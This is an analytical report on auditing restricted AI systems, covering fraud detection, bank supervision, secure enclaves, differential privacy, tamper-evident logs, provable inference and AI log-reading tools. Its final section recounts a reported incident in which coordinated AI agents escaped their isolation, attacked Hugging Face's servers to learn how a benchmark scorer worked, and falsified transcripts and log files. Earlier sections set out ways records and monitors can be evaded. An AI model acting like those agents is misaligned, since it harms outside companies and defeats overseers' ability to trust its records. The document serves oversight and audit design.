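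People can report a fraud only if they notice it. Stealing from a company usually leaves traces that a colleague, customer or supplier can see, such as a missing delivery or a strange invoice. A person typing questions into a restricted AI system may leave no trace that anyone else sees. Of the twelve misuse cases the NSA listed, only one began with a suspicious outsider, and several emerged only under polygraph. Tips would probably work better against a director who pressures staff to approve improper queries than against a chemist working alone. Staff would also need someone they could lawfully tell, since a secrecy agreement might otherwise forbid them from describing what they saw.

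### Frauds that nobody finds or commits

A share of known frauds doesn't measure how many remain undiscovered. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales tried to estimate that number using the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the largest US audit firms. All of its clients had to find new auditors, and regulators, journalists and investors also examined them more closely than usual. If Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, the extra scrutiny explains any additional frauds found among them.

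If investigators had found fraud at 9% of former Andersen clients and 3% of similar companies, ordinary scrutiny would have caught at most a third of the frauds at the other companies. It would perhaps have caught fewer, because some frauds at Andersen's former clients presumably went undetected too. The real data also gave about one third. From this, the economists estimated that about 10% of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. The result depends on Andersen's clients having been typical. If they were more dishonest than other companies, ordinary scrutiny catches a larger share of frauds than this.

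Detection shares also cannot measure deterrence. Suppose 100 employees consider stealing from their companies, and 60 decide against it because they know auditors check the bank balances. The other 40 steal in ways the auditors are unlikely to notice. The companies catch 20 of them: nine through tips, one through the external audit and ten in other ways. External audit would account for only 5% of detections and tips for 45%, even though the audits had prevented 60 frauds. Audits that deterred nobody could also account for 5% of detections. To measure deterrence, a researcher would need to compare similar organisations with and without audits, preferably with the audits assigned at random.

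The ACFE survey includes a weak version of this comparison. Organisations that carried out surprise audits had roughly half the median loss of those that did not, and caught frauds in roughly half the time. Deterrence and faster detection could explain these differences, but so could well-run organisations doing more surprise audits and having fewer large frauds for other reasons.

Deterrence may be the main benefit of auditing a restricted AI system. An auditor who reads 1,000 of a million records is unlikely to find any of ten improper queries, but an employee who expects to lose their career, and perhaps their freedom, if caught may not want to take even a small chance. Deterrence is more likely to work on an employee who is merely curious than on one who plans to use a weapon and doesn't expect to keep the job.

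### How far the auditors' defence goes

Auditors often reply that their mistakes look obvious only in hindsight. Investigators who know how a fraud ended can pick out the three suspicious letters from thousands of ordinary ones. An auditor who trusted Wirecard over its accusers in 2019 was also taking the same side as Germany's financial regulator. That year the regulator temporarily banned new bets against the company's shares and filed a criminal complaint whose targets included *Financial Times* journalists.

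They can also point to their limited mandate. An annual audit has to cover a whole company in a few months, for a fee the company will accept. KPMG wrote that a forensic investigation requires stronger evidence than an annual audit and may trace chains of transactions back to their origin. Applying that standard to every company would be expensive, and most of the investigations would find no fraud.

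Both points are reasonable, but they are weaker excuses when the missing check was easy. Asking a bank about a balance of several hundred million euros, or asking a depository what an account holds, requires no suspicion and no forensic team. The German regulator and the SEC's inspector general criticised professionals for falling short of duties that already applied at the time.

People who set up an AI audit can avoid some of this argument by writing down the compulsory checks in advance. They could require the auditor to get computing totals directly from the data centre every quarter, whether or not anything looks wrong. A manager could not then take the request as an insult, and an auditor who skipped it could not defend the omission as a judgement call.

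### Examiners with a desk inside the bank

Large US banks have government examiners as well as private auditors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, stations teams of examiners at the biggest ones all year. By law, these examiners may examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The banks pay for the examinations through fees but do not choose their examiners. AI companies have begun to cite this arrangement as a model for outside evaluators.

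An examiner who works in the building can ask for a document the same day, attend meetings and notice when people become nervous. Neither KPMG at Wirecard nor the Senate's investigators at the CIA had this advantage. Two official reviews describe how other examiners used it.

At Wells Fargo, employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) found that in January 2010, years before the scandal became public, its examiners knew of 700 whistleblower complaints about employees gaming the bank's incentive scheme. The examiner in charge raised these with the executive who ran the branches. The executive replied that the number was high because the bank encouraged staff to complain and then dealt with the complaints. The review found no sign that the examiners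 had tested this explanation or looked for the cause.

The bank, its customers and its employees had produced the kind of evidence that usually exposes fraud, and the examiners could have read all of it. They could, for example, have pulled fifty complaints and called the customers. The case became a public scandal in September 2016, when the OCC and other authorities fined the bank after a newspaper investigation and a lawsuit by the city of Los Angeles.

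The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, though not a fraud, is an even clearer example of supervisors who had access and did not act in time. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the insured limit, so customers had strong reason to pull their money out quickly, and they withdrew more than $40 billion in a single day. The Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) blamed the bank's managers first and then the Fed's own supervisors.

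At the time of the collapse, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had noticed weaknesses in how it managed the risk of rising interest rates but kept rating that area satisfactory, and the bank failed before they completed a planned downgrade. The review found that they had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and that when they did identify problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. Supervisory staff described pressure in earlier years to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion.

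More access would have changed little in either case. The Wells Fargo examiners should have questioned a convenient answer, and the Silicon Valley Bank supervisors should have followed their warnings with orders. An evaluator stationed at an AI company could easily develop the same habits after months among competent people who always have an explanation. Rotating examiners between banks reduces this risk, but it also removes them just as they begin to understand a bank.

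Secrecy made the delays easier. Examiners' findings are confidential, and a bank may not publish them, partly because a leaked warning could start a run. Depositors at Silicon Valley Bank could not see the 31 warnings, and the Federal Reserve released the supervisory documents only after the bank failed. A restricted AI system needs similar secrecy for its hazardous content, but a warning that "the custodian has not fixed a gap in its logging for 90 days" usually contains no such content. The access agreement could require the examiner to send any such warning, once the fix is overdue, to a named legislator or regulator without asking the custodian or the examiner's own superiors for permission.

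## Secure enclaves and software that reads the records for the auditor

An auditor who reads a secret record may remember what it says. The nonprofit OpenMined has spent nearly a decade working to avoid this problem. Its free software, PySyft, lets outsiders analyze data they never receive. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two trials of PySyft, one with a video platform in 2023 and one with Anthropic and a British government institute in 2024.

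### Dailymotion's recommendations

The 2023 trial was part of the work of the Christchurch Call, a coalition of more than 120 governments, online companies and civil society groups that formed after the 2019 terrorist shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand. Researchers wanted to know whether the French video platform Dailymotion gave suggestive videos extra promotion.

Dailymotion put a dataset on a secure server, linking each video's title and tags to how strongly its algorithm had recommended the video. The company also gave the researchers invented data, which they used to develop their program. They then sent Dailymotion their question, an explanation of their method and the program. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the program run, and the researchers received only the answer. The program found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Because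 the researchers never saw the data, the company did not need an extensive legal review. Twitter and LinkedIn took part in similar projects.

Beers and Toner think the same arrangement would suit the logs of other AI systems, including chatbots. But Dailymotion, which supplied the dataset, could refuse any question, as could every company that had used OpenMined's system by early 2025. A video platform has little reason to refuse a question about suggestive videos, but a director of a restricted AI system who had made improper queries would have a strong reason to refuse a program that counted unapproved queries by user. Beers and Toner therefore want a law that could make companies accept important research they would rather decline.

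When the company reviews the auditor's program, it also learns what the auditor suspects, much as the CIA could have learned what Senate investigators suspected from their searches. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both sides of an evaluation need privacy, and that current methods protect the evaluator's privacy especially poorly.

### Two secrets in one machine

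In the 2024 trial, Anthropic wanted to hide a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), and the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) wanted to hide its test questions. In a real test, questions about biology might reveal what a government knows about bioweapons. The weights and questions went into a secure enclave, which hid them from the machine's operator and let only code that both sides had approved use them.

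In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain that the partners used public stand-ins for the secrets. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, replaced Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced the institute's questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, using an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100, a chip for running AI models. Anthropic and the institute each approved and signed the code, and a shared log let both check every action. The researcher who started the job received the results, and the enclave then shut down and erased what remained.

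The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, so the participants spent nearly all the time agreeing on what to run. Beers and Toner give a looser figure of under two hours for running the evaluation. The enclave slows the chip by less than 5%. An audit of a million usage records would need a longer program than a five-question test, and lawyers and security officers on both sides would probably spend days or weeks reviewing it.

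The trial also exposed some gaps. The researcher could see the model's internal design, which a company would normally hide, and Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, though not its questions. Trask and colleagues warn that when many chips work together, the timing of their messages might leak secrets. Participants found the security evidence too technical and wanted something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser.

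OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that in 2026 two outside evaluators tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a secure enclave, using unreleased prompts. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that produces benchmarks. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the responses. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote for Google DeepMind that double-blind testing would be particularly important for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. The US standards agency, NIST, is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations, partly to inform voluntary standards.

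### An enclave audit, step by step

These trials tested models. In an audit of usage records, the log would be the main secret. A custodian with a log of 1,000,000 queries could proceed as follows.

The auditor writes a program that checks whether every query had an earlier approval and flags queries that look improper. Both sides read the program and agree on what may leave the enclave. This might be three totals and, for a cleared auditor, the record numbers of suspicious queries, with no text from the records. Both sides then compute the program's fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the program.

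Next, the enclave loads the program, and the processor computes its fingerprint and signs it with a key the manufacturer built into the chip, producing a report called a remote attestation. If the auditor sent a new random number beforehand and the report includes it, the custodian cannot reuse an old report. Both sides check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the one they agreed on. In the 2024 trial, the participants relied on checking services run by Microsoft and Nvidia. Anyone can run such a service, but the participants have to trust whoever does.

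The custodian waits until then to send the records, which are encrypted so that only the enclave can read them. The program runs, and the enclave outputs the agreed results and shuts down.

Attestation shows that the agreed program ran, but the program may still have flaws. If it crashes on a record and prints an error message that quotes the record, the enclave will release any hazardous content in the quote. A dishonest auditor could also leak text on purpose by choosing record numbers that encode it. The custodian can limit both problems by fixing the length of the output in advance. If the output is only three totals, for example, it can hold very little of the text in the records, whatever the program does.

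### What a custodian can do with the hardware

In 2025, several research teams broke the protections of widely used enclaves by attaching equipment to a server's memory. They could then read data that the enclave should have hidden or steal the keys that sign attestations. The chipmakers considered such attacks outside the scope of what their enclaves were designed to stop. Trask and colleagues had written that neither the cloud provider nor the account holder needed to be trusted, but these attacks suggest that anyone who can open the server does need to be trusted.

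A custodian that runs the enclave in its own building can open the server and might steal the signing key. With that key, it could run a different program on an ordinary computer, report that no queries were improper and attach an attestation that looks genuine. It could also read any confidential tests that the auditor had sent. It would gain nothing by reading the usage records, because it already has them.

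The 2026 evaluation of Gemini ran on Google's own cloud. This was reasonable for a pilot, since Google had no obvious reason to attack its own machines to see some test prompts, but it would be a poor choice for an investigation of Google's management.

The simplest defence is to keep the machine away from the suspect. An independent data centre could hold it under seals and cameras like those nuclear inspectors use. The auditor could then accept attestations only from particular chips that someone had inspected and installed there. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* favours a design that doesn't rely on enclaves. Computers with no outside connection would evaluate the evidence, and equipment kept as simple as possible would handle the most sensitive jobs, such as computing fingerprints and controlling what comes out. Someone would still have to guard the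 room, but people are used to checking locks and seals, while few can check the inside of a processor.

### Asking too many questions

Even if the enclave works perfectly, results that look harmless on their own can together reveal a secret. Suppose an auditor asks how many queries concerned a particular pathogen and gets 412, then asks for the total without one chemist's queries and gets 31. The auditor now knows that this chemist made 381 queries about the pathogen, although neither result named anyone.

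The same method works on text. A program could report whether the first letter of a particular answer is in the first half of the alphabet, then keep halving the remaining letters until only one is left. Five yes-or-no results can identify one character out of 32, so about 1,000 could reveal a dangerous answer 200 characters long.

Differential privacy limits this kind of leak by adding random noise to each result. It guarantees that a result would be almost as likely if any one record were missing. For any two logs A and B that differ by one record, and for every possible result,

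P(result from A) ≤ e^ε × P(result from B)

where ε, the Greek letter epsilon, sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, including a record can make a result at most about 11% more likely, so nobody can learn much about that record from the result.

A standard way to protect a simple count is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and a spread of 1/ε. With ε at 0.1, the spread is 10, and half the time the noise changes the count by less than 7. This makes no practical difference to a total of 1,000,000. But if the log contains ten improper queries, the published count will be zero or lower about 18% of the time. If the log contains none, the published count will be ten or higher, also about 18% of the time, so an auditor who sees a ten can't tell whether there is anything to investigate.

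The auditor could ask the same question 100 times and average the results, which would cut the typical error from about 14 to 1.4. But each question weakens the protection, because the values of ε add up. After 100 questions the total is 10, which allows a result to be about 22,000 times more likely with a record than without it, so the guarantee provides almost no protection. The custodian therefore has to set a fixed limit on the number of questions the auditor can ask.

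Noise that hides one record also does little to hide a trend. A competitor would still see the jump in the earlier example, where a six-person chemistry team's monthly queries rose from 2,500 to 12,000. To hide a year of one person's work, about 5,000 queries, the noise would need a spread of 50,000. With that much noise, nobody could find ten improper queries, or even 10,000.

Differential privacy is better suited to the public report than to finding misconduct. A custodian could publish totals for the whole organisation with noise added, while a cleared auditor received the exact results and the ID numbers of suspicious records.

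### A correct result from the wrong records

If the custodian deletes the ten improper queries before sending the log, the enclave will count zero and still produce a valid attestation, because attestation covers only the program. Beers and Toner list protection against deleted logs among the features OpenMined might add.

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which the software computes a fingerprint for each new record from that record and the previous fingerprint. In a simple example with four records, each represented by a number, the software multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new record's number and keeps the last three digits. For the first record, it uses zero as the previous fingerprint.

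| Record | Number | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone later changes 42 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 017 | 017 |
| 2 | 42 | 161 | 159 |
| 3 | 58 | 185 | 171 |
| 4 | 23 | 318 | 220 |

Changing the second record changes every fingerprint after it. An auditor who wrote down the fingerprint 318 when the fourth record arrived will notice that the chain now ends in 220. If the custodian deletes the second record instead, the chain ends in 262.

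Someone could easily cheat this toy rule by also changing the third record from 58 to 72, which would bring the last fingerprint back to 318. Real logs use a cryptographic hash function, which should prevent anyone from finding a substitute record that gives the same fingerprint.

The chain gives no protection if the custodian holds the only copy of the fingerprints, because the custodian can rewrite a record and recompute all of them. The custodian has to send the latest fingerprint to someone outside. Until it does, an administrator can alter a new record unnoticed, for at most an hour if fingerprints go out hourly, but for up to a year if one goes out only before the annual audit.

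The custodian can arrange the fingerprints in a tree, where each one combines the two below it, so that the auditor needs to hold only the top one. To prove that a record belongs to a log of 1,000,000 records, the custodian supplies that record and about 20 other fingerprints. The auditor can therefore check a random sample without receiving the rest of the log. A custodian that deletes old text after 30 days can keep the fingerprints, so the auditor will at least know how many records there were.

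None of this catches a query that the software never recorded, like the FBI's filter searches. The auditor needs evidence from outside the log to find such a query. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes network taps, devices that capture the traffic going in and out of the machines that run the model. The operator first commits to its records, and the verifiers then check a random sample of them. If the taps cover every connection, an unlogged query would leave traffic that matches no record. But someone the auditor trusts has to install the taps and make sure no untapped cable leaves the building.

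### Proving that the model wrote the answer

A hash chain would not detect logging software that stored a harmless reply in place of the one the user received. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that can expose such a swap. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider first commits to a particular model and can then prove that the model produced a given response. According to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), the provider commits by publishing a fingerprint of the model's weights, which takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers about 16 million requests. It then produces a proof for each request that reveals nothing about the weights. The auditor can check a response without receiving the model or having to trust the custodian's hardware, which an enclave would require.

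Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). One H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens per second. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check, and that proving a request takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as answering it.

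Proofs of this kind take a lot of computation, though less than they used to. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still reported that the best ones were thousands of times slower than running the model normally.

An auditor could also reduce the work by sampling, since FlashProve can produce proofs after the model has answered. Proving all 1,000,000 queries at 1,024 tokens each would take one chip about 108 days and produce nearly 19 terabytes of proofs. If the auditor instead picks 3,000 records at random from a log whose fingerprint is already outside the custodian's control, the custodian needs about eight hours to prove them and the auditor about 14 hours to check the proofs. These figures are for Maverick, and a restricted system may well be much larger.

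FlashProve has other limits. It handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, which a scientist would exceed by attaching a research paper to a question. Pogorelec notes that the team formally proved the protocol's security but doesn't promise that the paper, the proved version and the running code match exactly. The auditor presumably needs the prompt and the reply to check a proof, so for hazardous records the check would have to run inside an enclave or be left to a cleared auditor.

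More importantly, a valid proof can belong to a fake conversation. A custodian that wants to hide an improper query can type a harmless one into the same model, record the reply and produce a valid proof of it. The proof does not show who asked the question, when they asked it, or whether the conversation replaced another one. The hourly fingerprints limit the time for this, because the custodian would have to make the substitution before the next one went out.

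Other researchers are trying to make such proofs more practical or reduce the computation they need. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation and reveals only a few that the checker picks. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while an earlier full proof for a model with seven billion parameters took 388 seconds. The guarantee is weaker, since it relies on different models producing measurably different values. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a follow-up by an independent researcher, aims to prove the responses of models as companies normally run them, without revealing hidden prompts or reasoning. Both would matter for a restricted system, where the reasoning might be as hazardous as the answer.

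### AI models that read the log

Even if the enclave is trustworthy and the records inside it are genuine and complete, the auditor still needs software that recognises misconduct. A few lines of code can check approvals, but judging what someone was trying to do requires an AI model.

In December 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, which used its Claude models to summarise users' conversations, group similar ones together and describe each group without private details. Analysts could learn what people used Claude for without reading the conversations. To protect individuals, Clio left out groups below a minimum size. It worked well for questions about what thousands of people were doing, but ten improper queries in a million might be too few to appear, or might be placed in a large group labelled as ordinary chemistry.

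More recent software also helps people read individual cases closely. UK AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool for following the work of AI agents. It helps evaluators decide which parts of a transcript to investigate and check their interpretation against the original text. An auditor of a restricted system would want to make that check because a summary can be wrong, but it requires someone to read the original.

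Hugging Face had to stop using commercial AI services to read its logs of a break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to the headline of an OpenMined article. An auditor of hazardous records should avoid such services anyway, since using one means sending the records to another company. The auditor can run a model inside the enclave instead. The records may also contain instructions for the model that reads them, such as a sentence telling it to classify the conversation as routine, so the auditor has to test whether the model follows them.

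### Eight real cases and a thousand false ones

Suppose the software wrongly flags 0.1% of permitted queries, again producing about 1,000 false alarms in the million-query log. If it also flags 80% of improper queries, it finds eight of the ten. The auditor receives about 1,008 flagged records, of which fewer than 1% are improper. Because permitted queries outnumber improper ones by about 100,000 to one, the software produces far more false flags than true ones, even though it looks accurate by most standards.

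At a minute each, one person can read the 1,008 flagged records in about 17 hours. The software picks out queries that look dangerous, and many of the false alarms will be legitimate work on dangerous subjects. The reader will therefore see more dangerous material than in a random sample of the same size, which would contain mostly routine questions. The auditor can reduce this exposure by first checking who asked, when and with whose approval, and opening the text only if those details don't explain the flag.

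More sensitive software would catch more of the ten but also give the auditor more records to read. If it caught nine with a 1% false-alarm rate, the auditor would have about 10,000 records to read, roughly a month's work for one person.

The software could also assess each person's month of queries as a whole, which would help it detect a weapon project split into innocent-looking steps. For 200 staff, that is 2,400 assessments a year. A 0.1% false-alarm rate would produce only two or three false alarms, but each would cover about 400 queries, so the auditor would still have about 1,000 records to read, though in order and with their context. The false-alarm rate might also rise above 0.1%, because a month of anyone's work contains more that could look odd than a single query does.

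### When one disguise works ten times

With an 80% detection rate, the software would miss all ten queries in only about one in ten million audits if each miss were independent of the others.

But the chances of catching each query are not independent if one person wrote all ten. Suppose the software recognises 95% of plainly worded improper queries but only 5% of those disguised, for example, as questions about crop protection. If the auditor tests it on 50 plain and ten disguised improper queries, it will recognise 80% of them on average. If someone disguises all ten of their queries, the software will miss every one about 60% of the time, assuming each has an independent 5% chance of being recognised. If the disguise works for the same reason each time, the figure is closer to 95%, because a disguise that hides the first query will usually hide the other nine.

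Research on detecting lies by AI models, a related problem, has found failures of this kind. Goyal and colleagues discuss Liars' Bench, a collection of true and false statements by AI models. Existing lie detectors systematically failed on some types of lie in the collection, especially when the transcript alone did not reveal the lie. In their own experiments on four large models, giving a detector more access to the model's internal workings did not always help with types of lie that were not in the detector's training data. An auditor should expect the same pattern when people disguise their questions, although this is a different problem from models lying in their answers, and an average over many types of disguise can hide one that the software almost never catches.

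A second AI model from another developer may catch some of what the first one misses. If both models were trained on similar text and examples of misuse, it will help less than it would if their errors were independent. The auditor should therefore report the detection rate separately for each kind of disguise tested, and keep reading some unflagged records chosen at random. An expert could also spend a few weeks trying to get queries past the software, as a determined employee would.

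The auditor does have one advantage over that employee, because the software that reads the log can keep improving, while nobody can reword an old query undetected once the log's fingerprint is outside the custodian's control. A disguised query that gets past this year's model may be caught by one released two years later, and the employee cannot test the disguise against a model that does not exist yet. But the later model can reread the query only if the custodian still has the text, and under a 30-day retention rule the custodian would have deleted it by then.

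## The outside investigation of OpenAI's agent logs, August 2026

In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI reading the records of AI agents that had broken into another company. They had far more text than they could read, so they relied on an AI model to find the parts that mattered.

### The break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack software, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. Many agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. They began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages, which about 1,200 agents used as a message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. According to OpenAI's technical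 report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and announced two days later that its models were responsible.

### The terms

Two of the three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, a nonprofit that assesses the dangers of advanced AI systems. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and worked under contract to METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms in detail.

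The investigators visited OpenAI's offices three times between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models. The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. It also set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read came from 7 July or later.

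The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems, so OpenAI's staff extracted the data they asked for. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The morning after the first visit, OpenAI sent the investigators' first draft to their own accounts, which suggests that they had written it in OpenAI accounts. OpenAI could therefore presumably have read the draft as they wrote it, much as the CIA could read the Senate investigators' drafts.

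OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also cut some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

The published report opens with a statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Other auditors should include the same kind of statement, because readers can't see what a company has cut. An auditor who disagreed with an important cut would have to change the statement, and readers would notice.

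OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes. They admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again affected some of their judgement calls in drafting the report and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. METR takes no fees, but it has reason to fear losing access, much as a financial auditor may fear losing a client's fees.

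### What the investigators could not examine

The agreement excluded:

- the message boards that agents had used during training since May
- the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own network after 13 July
- whether agents used the board to attack companies other than Hugging Face
- whether the misbehaviour was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances
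- how training had produced the behaviour, and how OpenAI could correct it
- the full extent of the security breach
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes worked

Redwood Research adds that the investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims, some of which are important. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's current monitoring software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face if it had been running on these tests. That may well be true, but the outside investigators could not check it.

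Shortly before the work began, METR published a list of what a full investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises it. The investigators got only part of what the list called for.

| What METR wanted | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
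| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them on the third visit |
| Staff interviews | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreement |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The main model, an internal research prototype, powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI (2026) had announced on 28 July that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", and it told the investigators that its own researchers could not use the model either. Restricting a model that had just attacked another company was a sensible precaution, but it meant that the investigators could only read what the agents had done, not test whether they would do it again.

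### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and about 150,000 entries from the message board. At their request, OpenAI provided about 200 more transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries. The full set arrived late on the last day of the first visit. It amounted to just over 70,000 messages and files, because the agents had split many files into hundreds or thousands of pieces.

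OpenAI had chosen these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. This was a reasonable way to find attackers, but it could not reliably show how many agents stayed out of the attack or what those agents were doing.

On 3 August the investigators proposed a wider set of data. They offered to proceed without it if they could describe the gaps, and OpenAI accepted because collecting the data would take much more time. During the second visit, the investigators found that their transcripts covered only a minority of the activity related to the attack, and they included this in their next draft. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample, estimated the share at about 30%, and invited them back.

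For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address. It found 1,196, with 1,074 from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. Many were already in the earlier set, so the combined total was about 1,300. OpenAI still ran the search, but the selection rule was simple enough for the investigators to understand and publish, and it did not depend on anyone's opinion about which agents were important.

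After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. Once they had nearly all the transcripts, they could work out who had written and read each message, and they discovered large projects in which dozens or hundreds of agents looked for ways to fool the scorer. They also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, usually referred to an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments. They had previously thought it meant a stage of a project.

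On the third visit, the investigators also learned that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. A report based only on the original two-day visit would have left out the organiser's role and the falsified records, and the investigators would not have known anything was missing.

### Tracing 100 messages

Any message an agent posted appeared both on the board and in the agent's own transcript, so the investigators could test whether they had all the transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random, excluding files, and had AI agents search the transcripts for the point where each one was written.

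In the outside investigators' first attempt, which used the 285 transcripts, 15 of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate, so OpenAI took about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. It estimated that the true share was slightly higher because its search had missed some matches.

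With the larger set, the search found the exact action behind 93 of the 100 messages. For six more it found the probable author but not the action, usually because the transcript ended too early or a system reset had erased the relevant part. It could not trace the last message to any agent.

A sample of 100 can support a fairly strong claim about the total. Let p be the share of messages written by agents missing from the set. The chance of finding at most one such message in the sample is

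(1 − p)^100 + 100p(1 − p)^99

This probability falls to 5% when p is about 4.7%, so the investigators could be 95% confident that the agents in their set wrote at least 95.3% of the messages. Wijk and colleagues put the figure at "well over 95%", which is a fair best estimate, but the lower bound from the sample alone is only slightly over 95%. They also estimate that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. By the same method, 93 successes in 100 give a lower bound of only about 87%.

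The sample is much weaker evidence about rare events. The board held about 63,000 messages that were not files, or about 53 for each of the 1,200 agents. If the transcripts omitted ten agents with an average number of messages, a random sample of 100 messages would include none of theirs about 43% of the time. Those ten could have done something worse than the rest, and the test might not have revealed that they were missing.

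The test also covers only messages still on the board when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By then, agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it and could probably have deleted messages. The investigators found several failed attempts to delete messages and no successful ones, but they had no transcripts from those last days. Agents also communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the package store. The investigators did not check this figure carefully.

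An auditor of a restricted AI system could use the same test if a second record existed outside the custodian's control. For example, the auditor could pick 100 jobs at random from a cloud provider's billing records and look for each one in the usage log. If 70 of them were missing, the auditor would ask for the rest of the log before reading further.

### Records falsified by the agents

Agents falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had cheated. In their written reasoning about falsifying transcripts, they discussed fooling only this scorer, never people.

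All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but their software had already missed several of the obvious ones, including some by the agent that founded the message board. They argue that if agents had learned to falsify records without leaving a trace, the transcripts would probably also contain some partly successful attempts. This is a good argument about a group of agents that shared its discoveries on a message board, but it would be weaker for one careful employee working alone.

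Agents also commonly edited log files they could reach on their own machines. This did not affect the investigation, because OpenAI recorded the transcripts separately. A custodian should likewise keep its usage record off machines its users control. A tamper-evident log would not have helped, because the falsified entries were false when they were written.

### The suspect that read the evidence

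Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. Reading one million tokens at an ordinary speed takes about 50 hours, so even if all 1,300 transcripts were only that long, one person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They estimate that they used about $400,000 of free credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute, and they could not have searched the full set so quickly without the increase.

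But Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, so the investigators were asking a model to report on what other copies of itself had done.

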